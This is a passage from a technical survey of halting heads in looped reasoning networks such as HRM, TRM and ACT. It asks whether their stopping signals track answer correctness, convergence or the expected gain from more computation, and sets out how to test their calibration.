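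Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's released code also ignores the head during evaluation and almost always runs the maximum number of segments. They changed the code so that the head could end a run and tried two stopping rules on Sudoku. One stops the run when the halt value exceeds a threshold. The other subtracts the log-odds of the continue value from the log-odds of the halt value, converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and stops the run when that number exceeds a threshold.

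The two rules closely match the two accounts. The first is the confidence rule from the invented example. With ideal values, the difference rule gives 0.50 for groups A and B, since both are ties, and about 0.10 for group C, where continuing has a much higher value. HRM uses the difference rule with a threshold of 0.5 in training.

Ge and colleagues plot accuracy and average run length against the threshold for each rule. For both rules, they conclude that halting did not improve performance and that running the maximum number of segments gave the best results. The targets would lead us to expect this, because if a correct answer rarely goes wrong later, stopping early can save computation but can hardly raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues had claimed only that halting saves computation. They reported that HRM with adaptive halting came close to the accuracy of a fixed-length version while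 using far fewer segments on average. They also found that a model trained with a limit of eight segments became more accurate when it could use 16.

The experiment does not show whether confidence or gain is the better stopping criterion. That would require knowing which puzzles each rule stopped on, especially whether the difference rule stopped on wrong answers that never improved, and averages over a whole test set don't show this. The rules also have little room to differ on Sudoku, since a well-trained HRM often needs only two to four segments.

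### Choosing among several runs

A head that accurately predicts whether an answer is right should be able to choose the best of several attempts at one puzzle. Dillon tested this on Sudoku-Extreme with three TRM-style networks trained from different random initial weights. Each network received four rotated versions of every puzzle, giving twelve chains of computation per puzzle. Taking the answer from the first chain to halt solved 97.2% of the puzzles. Averaging the probabilities from all twelve chains solved 91.5% and used about ten times as many steps.

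On 86.3% of the puzzles, at least one chain halted at the first step, which Dillon numbers 0. Accuracy on these puzzles was 99.2%, compared with 78% on puzzles that took eight steps or more. This gap compares easy puzzles with hard ones, so it isn't strong evidence that the head assesses its own answers. A head that recognized easy puzzles from their clues, without examining the answer, would produce the same pattern. The group with eight or more steps may also include puzzles on which no chain halted before the limit, and results on those puzzles are little evidence of how accurate the answers the head accepted were.

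The first-to-halt result is better evidence because all twelve chains work on the same puzzle, so difficulty is nearly constant and the halting time has to distinguish good chains from bad ones. However, averaging is a weak baseline, since it mixes right grids with wrong ones. The comparison doesn't show whether picking the first chain to halt works better than, for example, picking the one with the highest output probabilities.

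Dillon also reports a correlation for the halting signal at five points in training. It rises from 0.76 after 500 training steps to 0.99 after 2,500 and 1.00 after 4,500. Dillon presents this as calibration and describes it as the correlation between "predicted halt and actual convergence", but gives no formula. "Convergence" could mean that the answer was correct or that the state had stopped changing, which is the distinction we need to make here. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration. If a head gave 0.4 to every wrong answer and 0.6 to every right one, its correlation with correctness would be 1, although its probabilities would be far off. The test set was large, at 38,400 Sudokus, but the result comes from one author and one kind of puzzle, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

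Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) ran a more demanding selection test in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*. They added random noise to TRM's state at every step, so that one network could make up to 100 different runs on a puzzle, and then chose the answer with the highest halting signal. The table gives the results for 100 runs on held-out puzzles of five types, including Sudoku.

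| Way of choosing an answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One run at random | 80.0% |
| Most frequent answer | 86.2% |
| Highest halting signal | 94.6% |
| Perfect choice (at least one run is right) | 96.0% |

Choosing the run with the highest of 100 signals works badly if the head makes confident mistakes, because one wrong run with a very high signal can be chosen over any number of right ones. The head's choices fell short of perfect selection by at most 1.4 percentage points, whatever the number of runs. The head could also pick out correct answers that few runs reached. On one puzzle that the ordinary network got wrong, only eight of the 100 noisy runs reached the solution, so a majority vote would have failed if the other 92 had agreed on a wrong grid.

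These figures show that the head ranks answers well, but not that its signal is calibrated. Each selection also compares a right answer with wrong ones, so the wrong ones may have fairly high signals as long as the right one's is higher.

### Correct answers and settled answers

The head could learn to predict its labels correctly in more than one way. It could detect broken rules, since a completed Sudoku is correct exactly when it keeps the given digits and repeats no digit in any row, column or box. That would be an assessment of the answer, but it would not carry over to questions whose answers cannot be checked against the input. The head might instead detect only that the state has stopped changing, which is close to Dillon's explanation of why the signal works.

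HRM can settle on a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) followed the network's state from segment to segment on individual Sudokus. Some failed runs wandered without settling. Others reached a fixed point, a state that the next segment leaves unchanged, whose decoded answer was wrong. Some runs stayed near a wrong fixed point for many segments and then jumped to the solution. For one such puzzle, Ren and Liu started the network from many different states and found that it moved towards either the wrong fixed point or the correct one, whichever was closer. The grid at the wrong fixed point broke fewer rules than the grids just around it, so the network would have had to pass through worse answers to reach the right one.

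They found the opposite on very easy puzzles. When only one row or one cell was blank, HRM often reached the correct answer within the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Training on partly solved puzzles as well as hard ones removed the problem. Without that fix, stopping early helps on such puzzles even with no penalty on computation, because continuing can make a correct answer wrong.

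The two cases together would test whether the head detects correctness or convergence. A head that detects correctness should give a low signal at a wrong fixed point and a high signal on a correct answer that is about to change. A head that detects convergence should do the opposite. Ren and Liu don't report the halting values in either case. They do use the head when they combine many runs on one puzzle, counting a run as failed if it doesn't halt in time and taking a majority vote among the rest. With this scheme and the improved training data, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 96.9%. That would be hard to achieve if most of the runs that halted were wrong, but the vote can still be right when a good number of runs halt on wrong answers, so we can't infer from this result what the head does at a wrong fixed point.

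The closest measurements come from TRM, for which Sghaier and colleagues report final log-odds of around +6 for correct runs and −6 for incorrect ones (probabilities of about 0.998 and 0.002). In runs that were stuck for several steps and then broke free, the signal stayed negative while they were stuck and jumped at the same step as the share of correct cells. Dillon found that the signal stayed below 0.5 on failed Sudokus even though typically only one to three of the 81 cells were wrong, so the head evidently doesn't treat a nearly correct grid as correct.

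Sghaier and colleagues describe their failed runs as oscillating within a limited region. A head that detected only convergence would also give these runs a low signal, so this result doesn't count strongly against the convergence reading, as it would if the runs had settled. The same difficulty arises in HRM. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared 93 solved Sudokus with 107 failed ones. On solved puzzles, the state's change per segment shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09, and successive states became almost identical. On failed puzzles, the state kept oscillating. The state can also settle at a wrong fixed point, but if most failures oscillate like these, a head that detected only convergence would separate right from wrong answers almost as well as one that detected correctness.

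Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes on HRM's states. At the last segment, a probe predicted whether a given cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy, but HRM fills in about 82% of cells correctly, so a probe that always answered "correct" would do about as well on a typical set of puzzles. Probes for repeated digits reached about 88%. Removing the directions in the state that the probes relied on harmed the answers about as little as removing random directions, so the network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read. All of these analyses ran the full 16 segments with learned stopping switched off, and they don't test what the halting head reads.

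One test is to compare the head with a rule that can detect only convergence. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) evaluates networks that stop once a step hardly changes the state, and counts "false halts", where they stop on a wrong answer. Applying such a rule and a learned head to the same runs would show how many settled wrong answers the head rejects. A network that settles on nearly every input would be especially useful for this. Es'kin and Smorkalov trained a relative of TRM to approach a stable state, and it solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. If it also settles on the puzzles it gets wrong, convergence can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a head that could would have to be using other information.

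### Trained and emergent self-assessment

If the head passes all these tests and predicts correctness accurately, even at wrong fixed points, it would be fair to say that the network contains an estimate of its own chance of being right. It would not follow that self-assessment emerged from learning to solve puzzles or to save time, because the developers trained the head to make this estimate by giving it a right-or-wrong label for every answer and penalizing each mismatch. Self-assessment would be emergent if a halting signal came to track correctness even though its training rewarded something else.

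Dillon's account of training shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Dillon reports that "halting emerges after solving": accuracy rises first, and the network starts to stop early only later. After 500 training steps, the network solved 10.2% of the puzzles and halted at step 15.0 on average. After 6,500, it solved 84.7% and halted at step 4.4. The labels are enough to explain this order. When only one answer in ten is right, a head that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones does best to output about 0.10 for all of them. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the network doesn't stop early until it is right more often.

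The heads of HRM and TRM are also very similar to probes, since each is a linear readout of the state that learns from labels. The main difference is that the head is trained together with the rest of the network, so its loss can shape the state to make correctness easier to read. We therefore cannot tell from a working head whether the state would have carried this information anyway. To find out, a developer could train the network on answers alone, freeze it, and then train a head on right-or-wrong labels. If that head did as well as one trained jointly, the network would have learned this information without the head's loss, although reading it out would still have required labels.

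Even then, the network might not use the information. Dillon writes that the model "knows" when it hasn't found a clean solution, but in TRM the head's output does not feed back into the state. A signal of 0.002 can keep a run going, but the next step is the same one the network would have taken with a signal of 0.998. When an evaluation runs all 16 segments regardless, the signal has no effect on the answer.

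Heads trained with a penalty on computation are a better place to look for an emergent distinction between right and wrong answers, because they are not trained on correctness labels. If such a head stopped on settled right answers and continued on settled wrong ones, its loss would not have rewarded that distinction. As with PonderNet, though, the head might have learned it only as a proxy for the expected gain from further computation.

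## Checking whether a halting signal is calibrated

The selection tests on the Tiny Recursive Model did not establish whether its halting signal is calibrated. Dillon claims "strong calibration", based partly on accuracies by exit step, but checking calibration requires comparing the accuracy at each step with the average signal for the examples that exited there.

### Choosing the event

A signal can be calibrated only for a particular event, so the tester has to choose one first. Under the self-assessment account, the event is that the current answer is correct. If the signal is a convergence detector, the event is that the answer will never change again. Under the cost trade-off account, a high signal should mean that further steps are unlikely to improve the answer.

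A signal can be perfectly calibrated for one of these events and poorly calibrated for another. In Gan and colleagues' looped model, 82.2% of the answers that never changed after the first loop were correct. A perfect predictor of stability would assign all of these answers a signal of 1.00. That signal would be about 18 percentage points too high as an estimate of correctness.

We can usually use the training labels to choose which event to test, but a PonderNet-style head has no such labels. Its signal is a stopping probability. If the model halts by random draws at exactly that rate, the signal is calibrated for the model's own stopping by construction, but this calibration gives no information about the answer.

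The tester must also decide whether to test the signal at each loop or the cumulative probability of having stopped. If the signals at the first two loops are 0.2 and 0.5, the cumulative probability by the second loop is 0.6. Pagadala uses this cumulative probability as the stopping statistic for Ouro's gate. It can never fall from one loop to the next, even if the answer gets worse, so it can't reflect a drop in confidence.

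### Recording every step

Next, the tester runs each input for the maximum number of steps and records, at every step, the halting signal and the answer the network gives when forced to exit there. Recording only the actual stops would leave out most of the low signals. If a network stops whenever its signal exceeds 0.5, for example, the tester would rarely see whether answers with a signal of 0.2 were mostly wrong.

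Pagadala ran every question through all four of Ouro's loops and applied the stopping rules to the stored records afterwards. This method is valid only if nothing recorded at a loop depends on later loops. To check this, Pagadala reran 600 questions with real early stopping under three rules, and the exit loop and the answer matched the stored records in all 1,800 cases.

The records should contain the head's raw output, because some systems adjust it before use. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small language model with halt and continue scores like those of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. At inference, the model adds 0.35 to the halt score to encourage earlier stopping. A calibration check on the adjusted score would partly measure the effect of that constant.

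### A separate curve for each exit depth

To draw a reliability curve, the tester sorts the answers into bins by halting signal, such as 0.80 to 0.85, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average signal. For a calibrated signal, the points lie on the diagonal. The tester should draw one curve for each exit depth, since pooling the depths can hide large calibration errors.

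Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions. It stops at step 1 on 800 of them with a signal of 0.95, and 760 of those answers are right. It stops at step 8 on the other 200 with a signal of 0.90, and 140 are right. The average signal is 0.94 and the overall accuracy is 0.90, so the pooled calibration error is 4 points. But the calibration error is zero for the step 1 answers, while the signal is overconfident by 20 points for the step 8 answers, only 70% of which are right.

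Pooling can even hide the error completely. If the early answers had a signal of 0.90 instead of 0.95, all 1,000 answers would have a signal of 0.90 and 900 of them would be right, so a pooled curve would show perfect calibration. Finer bins wouldn't separate the early answers from the late ones, because they would all have the same signal. Only splitting them by depth would reveal the error.

Late stops matter most for choosing between the two accounts. High signals with low accuracy on late stops could come from a head that stops because further steps look useless, or from one that estimates correctness badly. There are often few late stops, so a gap between signal and accuracy could also be due to chance. If only ten answers stopped late and seven were right, the gap would still be 20 points, but with a calibrated signal of 0.90, seven or fewer would be right about 7% of the time.

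Calibration is also worth checking separately at depths where the halting head had no training labels. The head in *RecurTrace* was trained on labels at depths 1, 2, 4 and 6, but the model uses it at every depth up to 16, so good calibration at depth 4 would be weak evidence of good calibration at depth 12.

### Calibration error, Brier score and ranking

Three numbers summarize the curves. Expected calibration error is the average gap between signal and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the signal and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Ranking ability, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.50.

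The table applies them to the 1,000 answers above and to three other signals for the same answers. In the last row, the signal splits the late answers into halves, with 95 of 100 right in one and 45 of 100 in the other.

| Signal | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 early, 0.90 late | 0.04 | 0.088 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 early, 0.70 late | 0.00 | 0.080 | 0.72 |
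| 0.95 early, 0.95 or 0.45 late | 0.00 | 0.068 | 0.75 |

Calibration error can't distinguish the last three signals, although one of them is useless. Ranking depends only on the order of the values, so it can't distinguish the first signal from the third. Either kind of fault worsens the Brier score, but the score doesn't show which one is present, so a report should give all three numbers.

Calibration and ranking also diverge in real classifiers. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) compares several training methods on one image classifier. One method had a calibration error of 1.65% and a ranking score of 92.9%. Another had a slightly larger calibration error, 1.86%, but a higher ranking score, 93.7%.

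### Calibrated signals that do not assess the answer

The constant signal in the second row is the simplest case. It is calibrated because it matches the base rate, the overall share of right answers. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that always outputs 0.5 when two classes are equally common. A threshold on such a signal leads to the same decision for every input. This failure is easy to spot because the reliability curve shrinks to a single point and the ranking score is 0.50.

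A signal that depends only on the difficulty of the input is harder to detect. Suppose the model answers easy puzzles early and hard ones late, and the input shows which kind a puzzle is. A head that outputs 0.95 for puzzles that look easy and 0.70 for those that look hard gets the scores in the third row. Its output is well calibrated, both overall and at each exit depth, but doesn't depend on anything that happens during the computation.

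The check therefore needs an input-only baseline, a separate predictor trained to predict from only the input and the step number whether the network's answer at that step is right. If the halting signal has a better Brier score than this baseline and is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, it probably carries information about the particular computation. If it only matches the baseline, its calibration is no evidence of self-assessment.

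The input-only baseline has to be strong. The halting head reads a state produced by several steps of processing, and difficulty may be easier to predict from that state than from the raw input, so a small predictor could do worse than the head for that reason alone. Using a baseline about as large as the network itself reduces this problem, and comparing repeated runs on the same input removes it. An input-only predictor gives every run on a puzzle the same value, so it could not have chosen among the noisy runs in Sghaier and colleagues' selection test better than chance.

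Pagadala's probe uses the model's confidence, the gate's output, the number of answer options and the length of the text to predict whether Ouro's answer will stay the same. In an exploratory analysis, its ranking score for this event was 0.689, compared with 0.603 for the gate. A baseline given only the number of options and the text length would show how much of the 0.689 comes from the questions.

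Recalibration after training can also mislead, because it can calibrate any signal, including one that training shaped only by a penalty on computation. Developers recalibrate a signal by collecting answers with known outcomes and replacing each signal value with the accuracy observed at that value.

Suppose PonderNet produces the ideal signals calculated earlier for three equally large groups of inputs. The first group has an accuracy of 0.90 and the second 0.50, and neither gains from more steps. The third has an accuracy of 0.50 that later steps would raise to 0.90. The signals at the first step are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.23. Recalibration changes 0.50 to 0.70, the average accuracy of the first two groups, and 0.23 to 0.50, the accuracy of the third. The new signal is perfectly calibrated for correctness, but it is 0.70 both for answers with an accuracy of 0.90 and for answers with an accuracy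 of 0.50.

So a tester should report calibration both before and after any such adjustment. Only the unadjusted result is evidence of whether the head itself outputs a probability of being correct. But a poor unadjusted result doesn't rule out self-assessment, because the head's output may contain the right information on a different scale. The ranking score helps here because it doesn't change when an adjustment keeps the signals in the same order.

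Finally, calibration can fail on new kinds of input. Pagadala chose one stopping threshold for the probe using six sets of questions, then applied it to Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that was not used to fit the probe or choose the threshold. The probe stopped the model at the second of four loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%.

That loss limits how well calibrated the probe can have been, although it doesn't measure calibration directly. The threshold was 0.961, so if the probe's estimates were right, fewer than 4% of the stopped answers (at most about 75) would have changed in later loops. The drop in accuracy means that at least 63 answers would have changed from wrong to right, so the probe can have been calibrated only if almost none of the others would have changed. Pagadala doesn't explain the failure, and the loss on a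 second unfamiliar set of questions was only 0.7 points. Anyone who relies on a calibration result should therefore repeat the check on the kind of input the system will receive.

### Calibration and good stopping decisions

Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration doesn't measure how well a network decides when to stop. They study early-exit networks, which attach classifiers to intermediate layers and stop at the first classifier whose highest class probability passes a threshold. These networks take their stopping signal from the class probabilities instead of training a halting head, but the argument applies to any stopping signal.

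Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that calibration holds on average over groups of inputs. If every exit gave the exact probability of each class for each individual input, all exits would give the same output, making the later ones pointless. Later exits are useful when they distinguish between inputs for which earlier exits give the same probabilities. Exits can be calibrated without doing this. For example, two exits that both output the base rate for every input are calibrated, but running the second adds nothing.

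A confidence rule runs the whole network for no benefit on hopeless inputs, like group B in the first invented example. Kubaty and colleagues therefore propose that the signal predict a different event, that the current answer is correct or that no later exit will be correct. They train small add-on predictors for this event while keeping the rest of the network frozen, and they measure how well a signal ranks cases where the event holds above cases where it doesn't.

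In one image classifier, ordinary recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.21 to 0.02, but accuracy at a quarter of the full computation rose only from 71.4% to 71.9%. The add-on predictors reached 73.3%, although their calibration error was 0.15. This error is expected because they are meant to give high values to inputs the network would get wrong even with more computation, so they look overconfident when scored against correctness. Kubaty and colleagues also made a calibrated network overconfident on purpose, which improved its trade-off between accuracy and computation.

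The paper describes its ranking score as a reliable guide to performance, which slightly overstates the case. On another classifier, the recalibrated version and the version with add-on predictors both had a ranking score of 0.76, but the version with add-on predictors was more accurate at all three reported levels of computation.

If right answers stay right, the proposed event fails to occur only when the current answer is wrong and a later one is right. Its probability is then 1 minus the expected gain from continuing. For the four groups in the first invented example, a signal calibrated for this event would be 1.00 on A and B, 0.60 on C and 0.91 on D. The event doesn't include a price on computation, because an answer that becomes right at the last exit counts the same as one that becomes right at the next exit.

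Kubaty and colleagues show that a calibrated estimate of correctness can be a poor basis for deciding when to stop. It is still an estimate of correctness, though, so their result is no reason to discount calibration as evidence that a network estimates its own correctness.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Reports that a network exits "safely" often rely on methods that choose the stopping threshold to keep the error rate below a set limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the method uses labeled examples to test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit. The developer may use any threshold for which the test rejects that hypothesis. A correction for running many tests keeps the chance that any accepted threshold breaks the limit below a chosen level, such as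 10%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the average error over repeated draws of the labeled examples and the new input. The method adds a safety margin to the measured error. With 100 labeled examples and a limit of 5%, it accepts a threshold that produces four errors, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%, but rejects one that produces five. The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any example. Without that condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

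A network that sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones breaks this condition. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) show in *Fast yet Safe* that early-exit networks need to satisfy it only on average over inputs. They tested four image classifiers with 100 labeled examples and allowed a loss of 5 percentage points relative to the full network. The networks ran about 61% fewer layers under a guarantee that holds on average, and about 46% fewer under one that holds with 90% probability.

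These guarantees do not show what the signal means. *Learn then Test* controls the error "regardless of the quality" of the model, and its guarantee would hold even if the stopping signal were a random number, though the method might then find no threshold that allows early stopping. The method can likewise set a valid threshold for a signal that tracks confidence, expected gain or convergence.

Whether a signal looks calibrated also depends on how error is defined. Jazbec and colleagues measure how much worse the early answer is than the full network's answer. On an input the network can't answer well at any depth, the two are equally bad, so stopping early adds no error and a signal that stops on such inputs scores well. Their label-free version measures only whether the early answer agrees with the full network's, so an early answer that matches a wrong final answer counts as a success.

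The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labeled examples, and they apply to the average over all inputs. The network in the pooling example would meet a 10% limit on the error rate, although 30% of its late answers are wrong. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (2024) makes the guarantee stricter by limiting the loss among all inputs that have stopped by each point in time. The network would still meet a 10% limit on the error rate applied this way, since its error rate is 5% among inputs that have stopped by step 1 and 10% among those that have stopped by step 8. The paper explains that no useful rule can guarantee such a limit for inputs that stop at one particular time without unrealistic assumptions. For late stops, a tester therefore has to rely on the measured reliability curve and its margin of error.

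## Separating confidence from the expected gain of more steps

On many tasks, a network that stops when it is confident will stop after the same number of steps as one that stops when more steps would improve its answer too little to justify the computation. On these tasks, neither good calibration nor a record of exit depths can show which rule a network uses. A tester first has to know when the two rules must agree, and can then look for inputs on which they differ.

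### When a confidence threshold is the best rule

Work on model cascades gives a precise condition. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a rule either accepts its answer or passes the input to a more expensive model. This is a stopping problem with two steps. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the rule that minimizes the error rate plus a fixed cost c for every input it passes on. Write a₁ and a₂ for the true probabilities that the cheap and the expensive model are right about an input. Accepting the first answer costs 1 − a₁ on average, and passing the input on costs 1 − a₂ + c, so passing it on is better when

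a₂ − a₁ > c

This is the price rule from the invented example, with a₂ − a₁ as the expected gain. A confidence rule uses only a₁ and passes the input on when a₁ is below a threshold.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that both rules achieve the same accuracy at every level of computation if a₁ and a₁ − a₂ put the inputs in the same order, that is, if the expected gain decreases as confidence rises. The simplest case is when the model that uses more computation is equally accurate on every input. The condition also holds if another step corrects half of the errors at every level of confidence. The gain is then (1 − a₁)/2, so with a price of 0.05 the best policy is to stop once a₁ reaches 0.90. A network that applied this threshold would stop on the same inputs as one that compared the gain with the price.

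In the invented example, groups A, C and D meet the condition because the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.09 to 0.00 as accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.95. Only group B fails it, because it has the same accuracy as C but no gain.

The proof assumes that the models are already trained, that the price of computation is the same for every input, and that the threshold matches this price. With more than two steps, the relevant gain is from continuing to the best later stopping point, which may be more than one step away. The proof also uses true probabilities, whereas a network has only its own scores, so a confidence rule can fail even where it would be optimal with true probabilities. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) shows an image classifier whose overconfident early layers passed a threshold of 0.75 too early, at layer 5, on a visually simple picture of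 a snake.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also tested cases in which the condition fails. In one, the first model had trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. The second model, which uses more computation, had trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence rule sent the second model pictures of other things, which it classified poorly, and a rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, the rule that used both models' confidence had little advantage. Results on ordinary benchmarks, where the later answer is better for all kinds of input, are therefore weak evidence of which rule a network follows.

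Another experiment used random labels for the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in an image collection. Neither model could beat chance on those classes, but the confidence rule still passed these images to the second model. Small predictors trained to estimate the gain from only the first model's output probabilities did better, because they learned not to pass on inputs with extremely low confidence. A halting signal can therefore depend on output probabilities alone and still follow expected gain, if it is high both when confidence is very high and when it is so low that more computation is unlikely to help.

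If the available information doesn't predict which inputs the later answer will get wrong, the best estimate of that answer's accuracy is the same for every input. A halting rule based on expected gain then reduces to a threshold on current confidence, so a head trained with a penalty on computation may behave just like a confidence detector.

Four tests can pull the accounts apart. The table gives what each account predicts in its pure form.

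| Test | Signal estimates correctness | Signal weighs gain against a price |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that no computation can improve | Long runs, often to the limit | Early stops |
| Higher price, same task and answers | Same signal at the same step | Higher signal, so earlier stops |
| Surface suggests the wrong difficulty | Depth follows the real chance of being right | Depth follows the real benefit of more steps |
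| Forced stops and forced continuation | Signal follows current accuracy, whatever later steps add | Signal follows later improvement, whatever the current accuracy |

### Inputs that no computation can improve

This test requires inputs with unpredictable answers, such as random digits (group B), and a comparison set on which the network is equally unsure at first but improves with more steps (group C).

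The best-known result of this kind is a by-product of the first paper on Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). Graves trained recurrent networks with 1,500 units to predict the next byte, usually a single character, in the raw text of Wikipedia, including its XML markup. For one of these networks, trained with a computation penalty τ of 0.006, he plots the computation spent on each character in short passages, along with the prediction loss and the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many characters.

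The network took more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. In a passage with markup, it also took extra steps on the opening brackets of XML tags. The same passage contained two ID numbers. Loss and entropy were high on their digits because nothing in the text predicted them, but the network did not take extra steps there. Graves calls this unsurprising, since more steps would not have improved the predictions.

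The network ran longest at commas and full stops, even though the next character is easy to predict there because it is almost always a space. It ran for fewer steps on the digits of the ID numbers, which are hard to predict. A rule that continued until the prediction was confident would have run longer on the digits than on the punctuation, so these results are evidence against reading a long run as a sign of low confidence.

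Graves suggests that the network uses the pauses to prepare for the next word or clause. The ACT gradient allows for this, because an extra step changes the state passed to later characters and can reduce the loss on them by more than the penalty for the added computation. On text, then, the trade-off account must include gains on later outputs as well as on the next one.

One plot from 2016 is enough to refute the general claim that exit depth in an ACT network measures low confidence. It doesn't establish how common the exceptions are, because it covers one network and two ID numbers, and the paper gives no averages over all digits or all punctuation marks. Extra steps also helped little on this task. The networks used far fewer steps per input than on the artificial tasks, and their error rates were close to those of networks without ACT. The errors come from the training text, but memorization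 can't explain the short runs, since the loss on the digits stayed high. The result doesn't extend to heads trained on right-or-wrong labels, which should keep a low signal on unpredictable digits.

A language model in *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) behaved similarly. It could take up to three extra processing steps after each token, and was trained to put probability on a "don't know" output whenever it needed one. In a sample passage, the model tended to pause for long after the word "traditional" but did not slow down while predicting a string of digits. This is again a single example, but Galashov and colleagues argue that their loss can in principle separate uncertainty that computation can remove from uncertainty that it can't. The loss is minus the logarithm of the expected probability of the right token, averaged over the possible stopping steps. If that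 probability is the same at every step, the average is the same wherever the model stops, so the loss does not favor waiting.

The main confound in this test is convergence. The best prediction for a random digit gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. A network can reach that prediction in one step and never change it, so a halting signal that only detects convergence would also stop early. Ruling this out requires hopeless inputs on which the network's prediction keeps changing from step to step.

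A defender of the self-assessment account would have to redefine confidence to say that the network was confident because its probabilities were as good as they could be. Confidence would then mean an estimate of zero expected gain from more steps, and it would be high on a digit that the network gets wrong nine times out of ten.

### A change in price with the task unchanged

The cleanest test is to freeze the network, retrain only the halting head under several penalties on computation, and compare the halting signal at the same step on the same inputs. The answers are then identical, so an estimate of their correctness should not change. If 60% of the answers in some group are right and the group's average signal goes from 0.3 to 0.7 when the penalty rises, the signal can't be a calibrated estimate of correctness at both penalties.

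Earlier stops alone are weaker evidence, because both a higher price and a lower confidence threshold can cause them. When each step repairs half of the errors, raising the price from 0.05 to 0.10 has the same effect as lowering a confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The two rules can be distinguished by which inputs stop early. Under a price rule, inputs with the smallest gains do so first, so D stops early once the price passes 0.09, while C continues until the price reaches 0.40. B stops at once at any price. Under a falling confidence threshold, B and C would always begin to stop early at the same threshold.

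The main confound is that developers usually retrain the whole network, which changes its answers too. This affects both the sweeps over τ in ACT and the results of Galashov and colleagues, who fine-tuned a second model with a loss that multiplies the value of a right answer by 0.99 for each step of delay. The second model stopped noticeably earlier and was only slightly worse at predicting text. This is consistent with the stopping signal expressing a price on computation, but the model may also have learned to reach good predictions sooner.

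The form of the price also matters. With a discount of 0.99, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if the probability of the right token grows by more than about 1% of its current value. That threshold is about 0.009 when the probability is 0.90 and 0.001 when it is 0.10, so the ideal signal depends on confidence even among inputs with equal gains. A tester who assumed a fixed price per step could mistake this dependence for self-assessment.

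A test with no price on computation is also useful. The model trained without the discount often answered before its last step, although waiting carried no penalty. Galashov and colleagues find this surprising and attribute it to the benefit of answering when ready instead of holding a response until the end. Whatever the cause, a price on computation can't explain these early stops.

### Inputs whose surface suggests the wrong difficulty

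A halting head could also learn what hard inputs usually look like. We can test for this with inputs that look alike but need different amounts of work, such as two long arithmetic expressions, one of which is multiplied by zero at the end. A head that tracks either the correctness of the current answer or the benefit of more steps should treat the two differently, unlike a head that follows length.

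In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (ICML 2026), Moosa, Lohit and colleagues made the most careful study of this question to date. They built ANIRA, a family of small looped models that set a depth for each token, and trained them on tasks where the amount of work an input needs is known. One version, ANIRA-E, sets the depth from the output of the first layers, before any looping. The other, ANIRA-O, has an ordinary halting head that reads the state after each loop. Both train under a PonderNet-style loss with a prior that favors short runs on most tasks, and neither receives labels for difficulty.

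In the MANO task, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression modulo 23 with 3 to 16 operators, in at most 14 loops. In BREVO, it reads a network of 3 to 30 nodes and lists every node that a given node depends on, in at most 6 loops. Accuracy was 94.3% on MANO and 100% on BREVO, and average depth rose with the number of operators or nodes in both versions. The online version generally used fewer loops for the same accuracy.

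Moosa and colleagues also trained on sentences from an artificial grammar and measured the work a standard parser does on each token. The parser's work correlated with expected depth at between 0.62 and 0.65 for the early version and between 0.46 and 0.49 for the online one. The prior for this task was flat and did not penalize depth, so depth can follow difficulty without a penalty.

The models matched depth to difficulty without learning a general method. On CLRS-Text, a set of classic algorithm problems such as sorting and finding shortest paths, the training data covered only some input sizes. The models used more loops on larger inputs, but accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from training, including sizes between two trained ones. On MANO, models without adaptive depth, and even one without loops, failed in much the same way beyond 16 operators, so the halting head is not the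 source of the failure. The online version did somewhat better than the rest, but its accuracy was still low.

The longer runs on failed inputs could reflect low confidence, but they would also occur if the head had learned that large inputs usually benefit from more loops, an expectation that would be wrong for these sizes. This is the main confound of the test. A trained head can only reflect what was true on average of similar-looking training inputs, so a mistake on a misleading input doesn't show whether its estimate of correctness or its estimate of gain was wrong. Distinguishing the two would require the accuracy at every loop for the unfamiliar sizes, and the study gives only the accuracy at the chosen depth.

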